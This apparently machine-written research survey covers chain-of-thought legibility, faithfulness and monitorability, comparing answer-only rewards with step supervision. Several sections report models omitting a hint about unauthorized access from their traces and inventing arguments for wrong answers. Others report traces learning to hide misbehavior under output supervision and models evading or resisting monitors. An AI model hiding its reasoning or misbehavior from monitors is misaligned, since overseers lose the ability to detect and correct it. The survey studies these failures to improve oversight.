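Rewarding language consistency reportedly lowered the model's performance slightly but made its traces more readable. A trace that is 80% English loses 0.2 points, compared with a full point for a wrong answer. This penalty can still have a large effect on easy questions. If every attempt in a group is correct and properly formatted, their rewards differ only because of language, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies those differences.

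The formula counts words, so a string of random English words would earn the full reward. A later training stage also used a safety reward that covered both the reasoning and the answer. R1's traces therefore don't show what an outcome reward produces on its own, though R1-Zero's nearly do.

### Illegible traces and two failed replications

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) covers 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, often wrote traces containing nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then gave a coherent answer. Claude models wrote more legible traces. Larger models' traces tended to be less legible than those of smaller models trained the same way, and traces were also less legible on harder questions.

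GPT-4o graded the traces for legibility, with higher scores meaning less legible text. R1 answered the first 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, with the answer options removed. It answered each question three times.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, did not reproduce the R1 result when using the same code and grader but running R1 on a different company's servers.

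| R1 run by | Average illegibility | Traces scored 7 or higher | Right answers | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

Both companies appear to have used the same compressed format for the weights. Novita's R1, which wrote cleaner traces, gave fewer wrong answers than Targon's, which one would not expect if the gibberish were part of how R1 reasons. The difference was largest on the questions where the original traces had been worst, with Targon's R1 wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. The most likely explanation is that Targon had set up the model incorrectly.

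Jozdien, who wrote the original study, replied that the evidence was convincing and that some of the paper's claims lacked good support. A faulty server doesn't fully explain the results, because it should garble the final answers too, and the study describes those as coherent. However, the answers are short, which leaves less room for errors to appear.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes another attempt to reproduce the R1 result that also found no gibberish. The worst trace was a long chemistry derivation with repeated second-guessing, but it was readable throughout. GPT-4o scored the same traces consistently when asked again, so the traces must have differed from those behind the original result. However, other grader models disagreed with GPT-4o, and the scores penalized coherent language switches and plain confusion, which readers can follow.

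A stricter definition of legibility gives very different results. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate traces from 0 to 4 on whether the user could follow them, regardless of whether the reasoning was correct. R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum on difficult benchmarks, and the lowest of the five models, Qwen3-235B, scored 97.3%. R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, however.

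These scores cover only questions the model got right. Emmons and colleagues chose this filter to avoid counting confusion as illegibility, but it also makes the test less sensitive to the failures that worry people most. It would have removed 42 of the 60 most illegible traces in Targon's run, because those traces led to wrong answers.

None of this retests R1-Zero, the model with the least pressure to write readably, or settles whether illegible text can help a model answer. The main evidence that it can comes from QwQ. Its accuracy fell by 53% when it had to answer using only the reasoning before the point where its text became illegible. But the cut removed everything after that point, including any legible reasoning, so the drop doesn't show that the illegible passages helped. A better test would remove only those passages, or cut legible traces at similar points. Jozdien also compared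 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found little overall relationship between legibility and correctness.

OpenAI's models provide stronger evidence of strange traces. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* cites reports by two evaluation organizations, Apollo Research and METR, of snippets such as "parted disclaim marinade" before legible answers. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* attributes similar phrases in OpenAI's o3 to drift, since nothing rewarded the model for keeping a humanlike style. The average gradient would allow such drift. The phrases could also have a use that readers can't see, but outsiders can't easily test this because OpenAI doesn't publish the full traces.

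Even a fluent trace may be hard for a weaker model to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how much traces from 12 reasoning models help weaker models, and found that traces from the best-performing models helped least. This matters because a developer may want to use a small, cheap model to monitor a large one's traces.

### Whether outcome rewards make traces more faithful

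A legible trace can still leave out what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the source of the hint experiments mentioned in the first section, measured how often models acknowledged a hint they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and R1 39%. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A.

Some hints should have concerned a monitor, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. For these hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

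Anthropic then tested whether outcome-based training would make the trace a fuller record of what the model relies on. It might, because hard problems require a model to use its trace. The researchers trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems and repeated the hint test during training.

| Questions used for the hint test | Early relative gain | Level where faithfulness stopped rising |
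|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 63% | 28% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 41% | 20% |

If the gains run up to those final levels, the starting points were about 17% and 14%. Much more training brought no further improvement.

The early rise is evidence that outcome rewards don't always make traces less faithful. But it was a side effect, because the reward depended only on the answers. A trace that admits to using a hint gets no more reward than one that doesn't, unless the admission makes a right answer more likely. So it's unsurprising that the rise stopped well short of full disclosure.

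Another experiment included the hints in training and rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answers they pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the training environments its traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often changed its answer abruptly or made up an argument for the wrong option. This doesn't show that training taught the model to conceal anything, because the reward was the same whether or not it mentioned the hint.

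Anthropic points out that these questions were easy enough to answer without a reasoning trace. On questions that require written reasoning, a model may be less able to leave out what it relied on.

OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor* (2026), reports that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' traces. Outcome rewards may be only part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace. Better general training and some architecture changes also improve reasoning without a trace. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through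 their traces.

### Leaving the trace ungraded

One response is not to score the trace at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers generally avoid training traces to "look nice". The laboratories reason that a model rewarded for an acceptable-looking trace may learn to hide its misbehavior instead of stopping it.

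Leaving the trace ungraded doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that traces can come to hide bad behavior even when the monitor used in training is given only the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too, as one would expect when the same weights produce both. The outcome reward can also favor such traces directly, because a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely. $P(\text{right}\mid c)$ is therefore higher for the steps in that trace, and training reinforces them.

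### Rewarding correct steps

The opposing argument is that scoring only the answer still affects the trace, because the reward also reinforces false steps in successful attempts. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied this in small models that answer questions about a given text. They call a sentence faithful if the text supports it, which is closer to what this report calls validity, since a model can write well-supported sentences that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

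On questions about news articles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave supported answers 67% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning traces had no unsupported sentences. During GRPO with a reward based only on the final answer, the answers became better supported, while the share of traces with no unsupported sentences fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that this reward makes the reasoning worse.

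Trace length could explain some of that decline. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a 10-sentence trace has a 60% chance of containing no unsupported sentences, but a 40-sentence trace has only a 13% chance. The lengths may well have differed, because on another model GRPO generated about eight times as many tokens as the method Nie and colleagues propose.

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the share of individual steps that the evidence supports, which depends less on length. GRPO did not meaningfully improve this share with Qwen2.5-7B, but they don't describe a marked decline either. The safer conclusion is that an outcome reward fails to remove unsupported steps.

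Their own method changes which tokens receive the advantage. They trained on questions that require facts from several documents, using a dataset that lists the evidence needed for each answer. A verifier checks every step $s$ against that evidence and returns $V(s)=1$ if the evidence supports it and 0 otherwise. In the version that worked best, the program multiplies each token's term in the update by

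$$M=\begin{cases}V(s) & \text{if } A>0\\ 1-V(s) & \text{if } A\le 0\end{cases}$$

A successful attempt now reinforces only its supported steps, and a failed attempt penalizes only its unsupported steps. In the percentage example, with a verifier that checks arithmetic, "10% is 8" would get +1 instead of −1, and "10% is 9" would get 0 instead of +1.

They also changed the outcome reward so that guessing no longer raises the expected reward. If the original model answers a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and a share $y_0$ wrongly, the reward is $y_0$ for a right answer, $-x_0$ for a wrong one, and 0 for declining an answerable question. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong on the test questions from the training dataset. With those rates, answering would have a positive expected reward only if the model had at least a 78% chance of being right.

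The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the step filter | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| GRPO with the new outcome reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Both changes | 82.4% | 7.3% |

During training with both changes, the share of steps supported by the evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Because the training rewarded this support, some of the gain may reflect steps that merely satisfy the verifier. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the gain over GRPO was only 6.5 points.

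Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the new outcome reward, which doesn't depend on the trace. The step filter lowered wrong answers by another 1.5 points and raised right ones by 2.6. It is therefore useful mainly for improving the reasoning itself, and it needs a dataset in which someone has already marked the relevant evidence.

When Nie and colleagues rewarded each supported sentence, the model learned to write sentences that were true but added nothing, a problem that opponents of graded traces worry about. They added a penalty for repeating earlier content. They also had the model rewrite its trace from just before the first unsupported sentence, so that training could compare two continuations of the same beginning. In the smallest DeepSeek model, training with this rewriting raised the share of supported answers from 66.2% to 79.8%, but only to 67.2% without it.

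The two positions concern different uses of the trace, so they conflict less than they seem to. Checking sentences against a document can improve answers about that document, and it doesn't involve scoring whether the model's intentions look innocent. But it can't detect when a model writes a true sentence to justify an answer it got elsewhere, as the models did with Anthropic's hints. Monitoring for misbehavior has no list of correct steps to check against, and the case for leaving the trace ungraded is stronger there.

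Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that measures how much a trace reveals about the model's own output, whatever that output is, without judging the trace as good or bad. A likelihood reward instead measures how well the trace predicts the right answer. They tested their reward on three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors, including one trained against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three, and traces became more consistent with the outputs. Used alone, though, this reward could also favor a trace that only states the answer, so better consistency doesn't guarantee a fuller account of how the model reached it.

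## Comparison: models that are trained on correct steps

An outcome reward gives a false step the same credit as a true one whenever the answer comes out right. The obvious cure is to show the model correct steps and train it on all of them. For a question $x$, a correct trace $z$ and an answer $y$, the full loss (before averaging over tokens) is

$$-\log p(z\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x,z)$$

The first term trains the model to write the steps. The second trains it to give the answer after them, but doesn't determine how it gets that answer. Because the question is still in the text, the model can lower the second term either by reading the result from the trace or by working it out again from the question. If every training trace is correct, both methods give the same answer and the same loss.

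Only an experiment can show which route a model takes and whether the steps it writes are valid. Steps in ordinary language are hard to check, so several researchers have used artificial tasks where a program can check every step. Most of their models are small transformers trained from scratch.

### Searching a maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces record the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of cells to explore. For each cell, it adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It moves the cell with the lowest total to a closed list, adds that cell's free neighbors to the open list, and repeats until it moves the goal to the closed list.

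A program replays each trace the model writes. It rejects the trace if, for example, a step enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It doesn't check whether the search chose the best cell each time.

The model starts with about 380 million random weights, so everything it learns comes from 500,000 example mazes. One version was trained on mazes without loops and another on grids with randomly placed walls. The table gives results, in percent, on new mazes of the same kind and on cave-like mazes that neither version had seen.

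| Training mazes | Training traces | Same kind: solved | Solutions with a valid trace | Caves: solved | Solutions with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0 | – | 0.1 | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9 | 97.7 | 0.0 | – |
| No loops | From other mazes | 83.3 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 81.1 | 62.1 | 85.2 |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 0.0 |

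Models trained only on correct traces still wrote an invalid trace before 2.3% of their solutions to loop-free mazes and 18.9% of their solutions to random-wall mazes.

The second figure is uncertain because the figure for a repeat run with different starting weights is 58.9%, where the table has 81.1%. But all five validity figures for the repeat run are just below the share of mazes solved, which suggests that they are shares of all mazes rather than of solved mazes. If so, about 91% of that run's solutions had a valid trace. The program also rejects a faultless search if it leads to a different path from the one the model then gives. Both paths can be correct in a grid with loops, so some of the "invalid" traces are sound derivations that don't match the answer.

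The share of solutions with a valid trace fell further when mazes needed longer searches than those in training. A model trained on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 68% of new mazes that needed searches of that length, and 88% of those solutions had a valid trace. It solved 16% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 52% of those solutions had a valid trace.

### Traces from the wrong maze

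For the rows marked "from other mazes", Valmeekam and colleagues paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze but kept its own correct path as the answer. The models learned to write searches unrelated to the maze they were given. They still solved far more loop-free mazes than a model trained on paths alone, and on random-wall mazes they did much better than models trained on correct traces.

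Valmeekam and colleagues argue that training traces help because they are consistent, not because of their meaning. In a smaller experiment, replacing some of the traces with traces from other mazes lowered accuracy, and replacing nearly all of them raised it again. But part of the benefit may come from the network learning how grids work, since another maze's trace still shows which cells are neighbors and how distances add up. Training on traces with no information about grids would test this.

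They then applied GRPO to the trained models. The next table combines their percentages for the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes.

| Share of all random-wall mazes | Before GRPO | Halfway | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, valid trace | 45.6% | 53.8% | 38.7% |
| Solved, invalid trace | 10.6% | 28.6% | 50.4% |
| Solved in total | 56.2% | 82.4% | 89.1% |

In the first half of training, solutions with valid and invalid traces both became more common. In the second half, invalid traces replaced valid ones. Across five kinds of maze, the main new fault was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, which rose from 18% to 40% of responses. The model was apparently leaving out the steps that open cells. An outcome reward wouldn't penalize this if those steps no longer affected the path.

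The loop-free model didn't deteriorate in this way. The share of its solutions with a valid trace rose from 97.1% to 98.2%, while the share of mazes it solved rose from 80% to 90%. So reinforcement learning raised accuracy in both models but didn't reliably make the traces more valid. The model trained on mismatched traces solved 99.5% of loop-free mazes without writing any valid traces.

### School mathematics beyond the training depth

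A maze search is a log of moves, which does not closely resemble the reasoning people usually read. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on iGSM, a generator of artificial school-mathematics problems. One problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of two types in each manatee, adds an irrelevant fact about walruses, and asks for the number of organs in the marsh. Each sentence of the trace defines one quantity and calculates it from earlier ones. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept, and 21 + 18 gives 16.

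Because the generator records which quantities each step needs, a program can check the whole trace. A valid trace must parse, define each name before using it, use exactly the right inputs at every step, get the arithmetic right and end with the requested quantity.

The model has 124 million weights and was trained only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps, for problems of up to 15 operations. Puduppully and colleagues tested it on 4,096 new problems at each depth.

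| Operations | Right answer, valid trace | Right answer, invalid trace | Wrong answer, valid trace | Wrong answer, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 (98.3%) | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) | 29 (0.7%) |
| 20 | 3,154 (77.0%) | 256 (6.3%) | 132 (3.2%) | 554 (13.5%) |
| 23 | 1,626 (39.7%) | 750 (18.3%) | 109 (2.7%) | 1,611 (39.3%) |

These percentages are shares of all problems, so 39.7% doesn't mean that 60% of the right answers had a faulty derivation. Someone who sees a right answer and wonders whether to trust the steps needs the share of right answers that followed a valid trace. That share was 99.5% at 15 operations, 92.5% at 20, and 68.4% at 23, where the model gave 2,376 right answers.

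The change between 20 and 23 operations came from the model writing many more invalid traces, not from invalid traces becoming more likely to end in the right answer. After an invalid trace, the answer was right 32% of the time at both depths, and 41% at 15 operations (from only 49 traces). After a valid trace, it was right at least 93% of the time at all three depths.

The 750 right answers with an invalid trace at 23 operations had these faults:

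| First fault found | Traces |
|---|---|
| The trace doesn't parse, for example because of an undefined symbol | 352 |
| Reference, order or repeated definition | 14 |
| Arithmetic | 0 |
| Wrong input that made no difference to the value | 234 |
| Wrong input, with the error later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| Other wrong inputs | 24 |
| Other mismatches with the problem | 7 |

In one problem, a quantity is seven more than the number of organs in each owl, but the model's trace adds seven to the number of cells in each owl. Both numbers happen to be zero, so the answer is unaffected. Slightly more than half of the 750 traces have a fault of this sort, and the share rises to 78% for problems with 20 operations. The arithmetic in these traces is correct, so a reader can find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

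iGSM makes such lucky escapes common. It has only 23 possible values, and zeros spread through multiplication, so a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. In ordinary mathematics, more of these wrong inputs would lead to wrong answers. The program is also lenient in one respect, because it doesn't check which operation combines two quantities. That accounts for 124 of the 132 valid traces with wrong answers at 20 operations.

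The size of the decline also depends on the training run. Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, reported a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of problems at 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe and got 39.7%, which rose only to 41.3% when they doubled the length of training.

Mismatched traces did not help on these problems, so the maze result isn't a general rule. On problems with 15 operations, a model trained on traces from other problems got 19.9% right, compared with 24.7% for a model trained on answers alone and 98.8% for the model trained on correct traces. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the unfamiliar mazes only changed the layout of a fixed grid, whereas deeper iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence.

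Partly scrambled traces worked better. When the tokens in the first 10% of each training trace's sentences were in random order, the model scored 60.1% at 23 operations, about the same as with clean traces (58.0%). None of its traces passed the check, but this failure rate overstates the damage, since about four fifths of the tokens in the training traces still formed an ordinary derivation. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model still got 74.9% right at 15 operations. A trace can evidently help the model answer correctly without being a valid derivation from start to finish.

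Even a tidy trace can reflect the training data more than the question. In every training problem, the question is about the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems built with 20 operations. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question.

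### When answers run ahead of the steps

These results describe finished models, whereas Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, followed 12-layer transformers through 200,000 training steps. The models learned facts about 1,000 invented entities and answered questions that combined them, such as which of three people is tallest. For that question, the correct trace lists the three heights, and the answer names the tallest person. The test questions used only people the model had seen in single facts but not in combined questions.

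At regular points they subtracted the share of responses in which both trace and answer were right from the share with a right answer:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{answer right})-P(\text{answer and trace right})$$

The gap was near zero at first, when the model could do neither. It then grew, peaked and closed late in training. The gap was larger and took longer to close for questions about more entities. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the model learns a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the steps, and they recommend longer training to close the gap.

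The gap may arise even if the model takes no shortcut. A model can pick the tallest person from roughly correct heights, but its trace counts as right only if every height is exact. If the model gets each height right 70% of the time, independently, the whole list is right 34% of the time for three people and 17% for five. A model that always used its own list could therefore show a gap that grows with the number of people. On a sorting task, the answers also earned partial credit while the combined score did not, which widens the gap. By the end of training, the sorting traces were more accurate than the answers (99% against 92% with three entities).

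Correct steps didn't guarantee a correct answer either. In another task, the model had to find the one entity that met several conditions. With one trace layout, it listed the candidates for each condition perfectly on the test questions but named the right entity only 1% of the time. The trace ended before the hard part, comparing the lists, so the model had to do that without written steps.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, changed a model's written step to test whether its final answer depended on that step. Their three-layer transformers solved problems in arithmetic modulo 97, such as 2 × 9 − 19, with 18 − 19 as the only intermediate step. In some training examples, the researchers put a random number in place of a number in the question (with probability $\varepsilon_1$) or the result carried into the step, such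 as the 18 here (with probability $\varepsilon_2$). They always computed the final answer from the original numbers.

When exactly one of the two is corrupted, the odds that the question is the reliable one are

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1\,(1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

With 1% noise in the questions and 10% in the steps, the odds are 11 to 1 that the question is right when the two disagree, so a model that has learned to ignore the step gets a lower loss. The models learned this in stages. At first they calculated the answer from the step and were right about 90% of the time. Then they spread their probability almost evenly over all answers whenever the question and step disagreed. Finally they calculated the answer from the question alone and were right about 99% of the time. They still wrote the step, but changing it no longer changed the answer.

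Without noise, the models kept using the step until the end of training, although using the question would have given the same loss. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since reaching the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the question. When the question was made harder relative to the step, the models tolerated more noise before they began to skip the step. The timing and the stage at which a model ended up both varied between random seeds.

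Longer training thus made answers and traces match more closely in one experiment and less closely in the other, because the training data differed. Pengmei and colleagues used only correct traces, so the model wrote better traces as it learned the data. The model in Wang and colleagues' experiment learned to rely less on the steps because they were less reliable than the questions.

Real training data often resemble the noisy case. A filter that keeps every trace ending in the right answer, like the one in TRICE, also keeps wrong steps that did not prevent a correct answer, so the traces contain more errors than the questions and answers. If a model can work out the answer directly from the question, long training on such data could teach it to ignore the steps it writes, even though it is trained to predict every step.

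### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

A transformer trained only on mazes lacks the knowledge that a pretrained model uses in its reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues say that their results don't carry over directly to the most capable models. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also notes that small language models are especially prone to invented steps and early arithmetic errors, so their fault rates probably overestimate those of larger models.

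The best test of this objection comes from Valmeekam and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the search written out in English sentences.

| Training traces | Loop-free mazes: solved | Mazes with long corridors: solved | Caves: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| From other mazes | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

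When the pretrained model was trained on correct traces, all of its solutions to the first two kinds of maze followed a valid trace. That supports the objection, since it came much closer to the ideal than the small models did. But in the caves, only 33.7% of its solutions had a valid trace, so pretraining did not remove the weakness on unfamiliar problems.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen solved about 1% of the loop-free mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on mismatched traces improved greatly on this. Fine-tuning on paths alone helped even more, so the mismatched traces added nothing. They acknowledge that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and only needed to learn the answer format.

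Fine-tuned language models show similar faults outside mazes. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained Llama and Qwen models with one to two billion weights to answer questions about a given text. Each trace names the type of question and the relevant fact, so a program can check both. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on deliberately wrong traces didn't consistently lower accuracy. (The 28% appears to be a share of all problems, so it would also reflect cases in which the trace was wrong.)

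Larger models, not only tiny ones, can reach right answers by wrong steps. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, cites a benchmark on which invalid traces with right answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics. That figure does not show how often the models would have done so with better supervision.

Reinforcement learning looks better in pretrained models than in the maze experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if a language model judges the reasoning correct as well as the answer. By this measure, a model rewarded for its answers clearly outperformed the original on two years of AIME problems, even with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that this training made traces on GSM8K more coherent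 from step to step, but cautions that coherent steps can still form an invalid derivation. Both papers use language models as judges, which are less dependable than a program that replays every step.

There is also evidence that supervising the steps helps pretrained models. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Uesato and colleagues, in which people labeled the errors in GSM8K solutions. Models trained with feedback on answers got about as many answers wrong as models trained with feedback on steps, but they reached more of their right answers through wrong steps.

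The percentages from the small models therefore shouldn't be applied to large ones, but the kinds of fault can be. A model trained to predict every token of the trace can still reach a right answer after invalid steps, or give an answer that doesn't depend on its steps. Finding either fault in a model trained only on answers therefore doesn't show that the answer-only loss caused it. Showing that requires fine-tuning the same starting model on full traces and giving both versions the same test, including problems unlike the training data.

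Training on teacher traces can correct one fault and not another. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, it restored missing traces in three of the four models, so the training data and loss are largely responsible for that fault. In ranking, however, the student that copied its teacher's traces contradicted itself by reversing its verdicts more often than the student that never had those traces as targets.

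## Models that can answer without writing the steps

The small arithmetic models learned to ignore a written step because they could also calculate the answer from the question. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a model fails at a task unless it writes out steps, the trace must carry part of the computation, so a reader can learn from it how the model reached its answer. If the model can succeed without writing the steps, it may have the answer before it begins the trace, and the trace may only justify that answer afterward. Fine-tuning that scores only the final answer does not prevent this.

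### Why some answers need written steps

In a transformer, attention reads earlier positions only from the layer below, so the network can use a result from layer 10 in layer 11 but not in layer 9. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the calculation normally needs at least one layer per step, and the number of layers is fixed. Writing a result down gets around this limit, because the new token enters at the bottom of the network and the next prediction can use all the layers again. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theory that a model can solve tasks of any depth if its trace is long enough, but that without a trace it can't solve inherently serial tasks, such as keeping track of a changing state, once the input is long enough.

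Rows of dots give the network more positions to work on in parallel, but they don't get around the limit because they carry no result back to the bottom layer. They can still help with a task that splits into parallel parts. A model might fail such a task when it has to answer immediately and succeed after a long trace, even though it needed only the trace's length and dots would have worked as well as the reasoning.

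A model can also need a reasoning trace for its format. Before fine-tuning, Mendi and Bent's Qwen3-8B almost never stayed silent with its reasoning off. Training on the decision token alone was enough to make it stay silent at most of the right moments without a trace. What a model can't do without a trace depends on how developers have trained it to behave without one, and answer-only fine-tuning changes that behavior.

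### When the trace is needed but leaves something out

Even if the trace's content matters, it may omit what a reader wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) divides necessity into four levels. In its running example, a model diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and personal details, while a monitor tries to tell from the trace whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

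| Level | What the model needs the trace for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without reasoning |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | Converting the laboratory values takes written steps, but age can enter afterward in a single prediction |
| 2 | Handling the monitored factor | Age subtly biases the written calculation and can't act separately from it |
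| 3 | A run of consecutive predictions devoted mainly to that factor | The model has to reason at length about age |

To find out how often a factor mattered, they compare the model's answers with the factor present and absent. Let $p_1$ be how often the model reaches a given diagnosis after reasoning when the record includes the factor, and $p_0$ how often it does so when the record leaves it out. Then at least a share

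$$R=\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

of those diagnoses depended on the factor. If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, then sex influenced at least a fifth of the right answers. Bürger and colleagues divide the share of traces that acknowledge the influence by $R$ and cap the result at 1. If only 5% of the traces acknowledged it here, the score would be 0.25.

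For level 1, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model gave the diagnosis less than 1% of the time without reasoning. On a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers that needed a trace, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the traces. The researchers also found failures at level 2, and they conclude that a monitor can't necessarily rely on a trace just because the model needs it.

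The model may not have been hiding anything, since a patient's sex is a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis. But the result shows that even when a model needs a trace to reach its answer, the trace can omit something that influenced that answer. Their 1% test also relies on switching reasoning off, so it could count some cases where the model needed only the format. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become dependable at level 3, provided the reasoning is legible, no training has pushed the model to disguise it, and the model has little control over what it writes. They think Emmons, Jenner and colleagues' successful tests were very likely at that level.

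### How long a chain answer-only training can teach

Answer-only training could in principle teach a model to do more of its reasoning internally. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far this goes with a path-finding task. The task uses a star graph, which has several branches of equal length running out from one source, such as S–4–9–2, S–7–1–6 and S–3–8–5. The prompt lists the connections and gives a goal at the end of one branch, say 6. The model has to answer with only the first node on that branch, 7. Since the branches look alike from the source, it has to trace the path back from 6 to 1 to 7.

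Ashuach and colleagues used the same task with five branches. They count this example as two steps, while Xu and colleagues count it as three. The table gives the longest chain on which each model beat guessing, in both counts.

| Model | How it learned the task | Steps, Ashuach and colleagues' count | Steps, Xu and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch on answers | 2 | 3 |
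| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuned on answers | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned on answers | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on answers | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on answers | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on answers | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 6 | 7 |

A fine-tuned model thousands of times larger than the small transformer handled only two more steps. Increasing model size mainly improved performance with more branches. Ashuach and colleagues also gave their models a dot for each step, but the two Qwen models' accuracy still fell to chance after two and three steps.

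The loss explains much of this, because partial progress doesn't lower it. With five branches, a model that has learned only to name some neighbor of the source is right one time in five, for an average loss of $\ln 5 = 1.61$. A model that traces most of the path and then loses it also has to guess, so its loss is the same. In the training runs, models first learned to pick a neighbor, then either learned the whole procedure or, like the small transformer, memorized the training graphs.

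So the main obstacle is learning the procedure, not carrying it out. No model trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps (as Xu and colleagues count them) did better than guessing. Yet models trained on shorter paths could handle up to eight steps at test time, although their accuracy fell as the paths got longer. A model trained to write out the path solved 20-step graphs after only 20 updates.

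*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in GPT-2 when it was given a series of internal steps to work through before answering grade-school mathematics problems. When training scored only the final answer, the model did no better than one without those steps. Most of the gradient reached the first internal step, and little reached the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues show that supervising a model's internal states during training makes much longer unwritten chains possible.

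These limits of two to four steps probably understate what ordinary answer-only data can teach, because they come from an unusually hard learning problem. Xu and colleagues trained each model on paths of one length, so that it couldn't learn short paths first and build on them. In an experiment they cite by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on a mix of short and long paths handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly. Real fine-tuning data also mix easy and hard problems, and real problems often offer shortcuts that a star graph rules out.

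### Training a student to do without the trace

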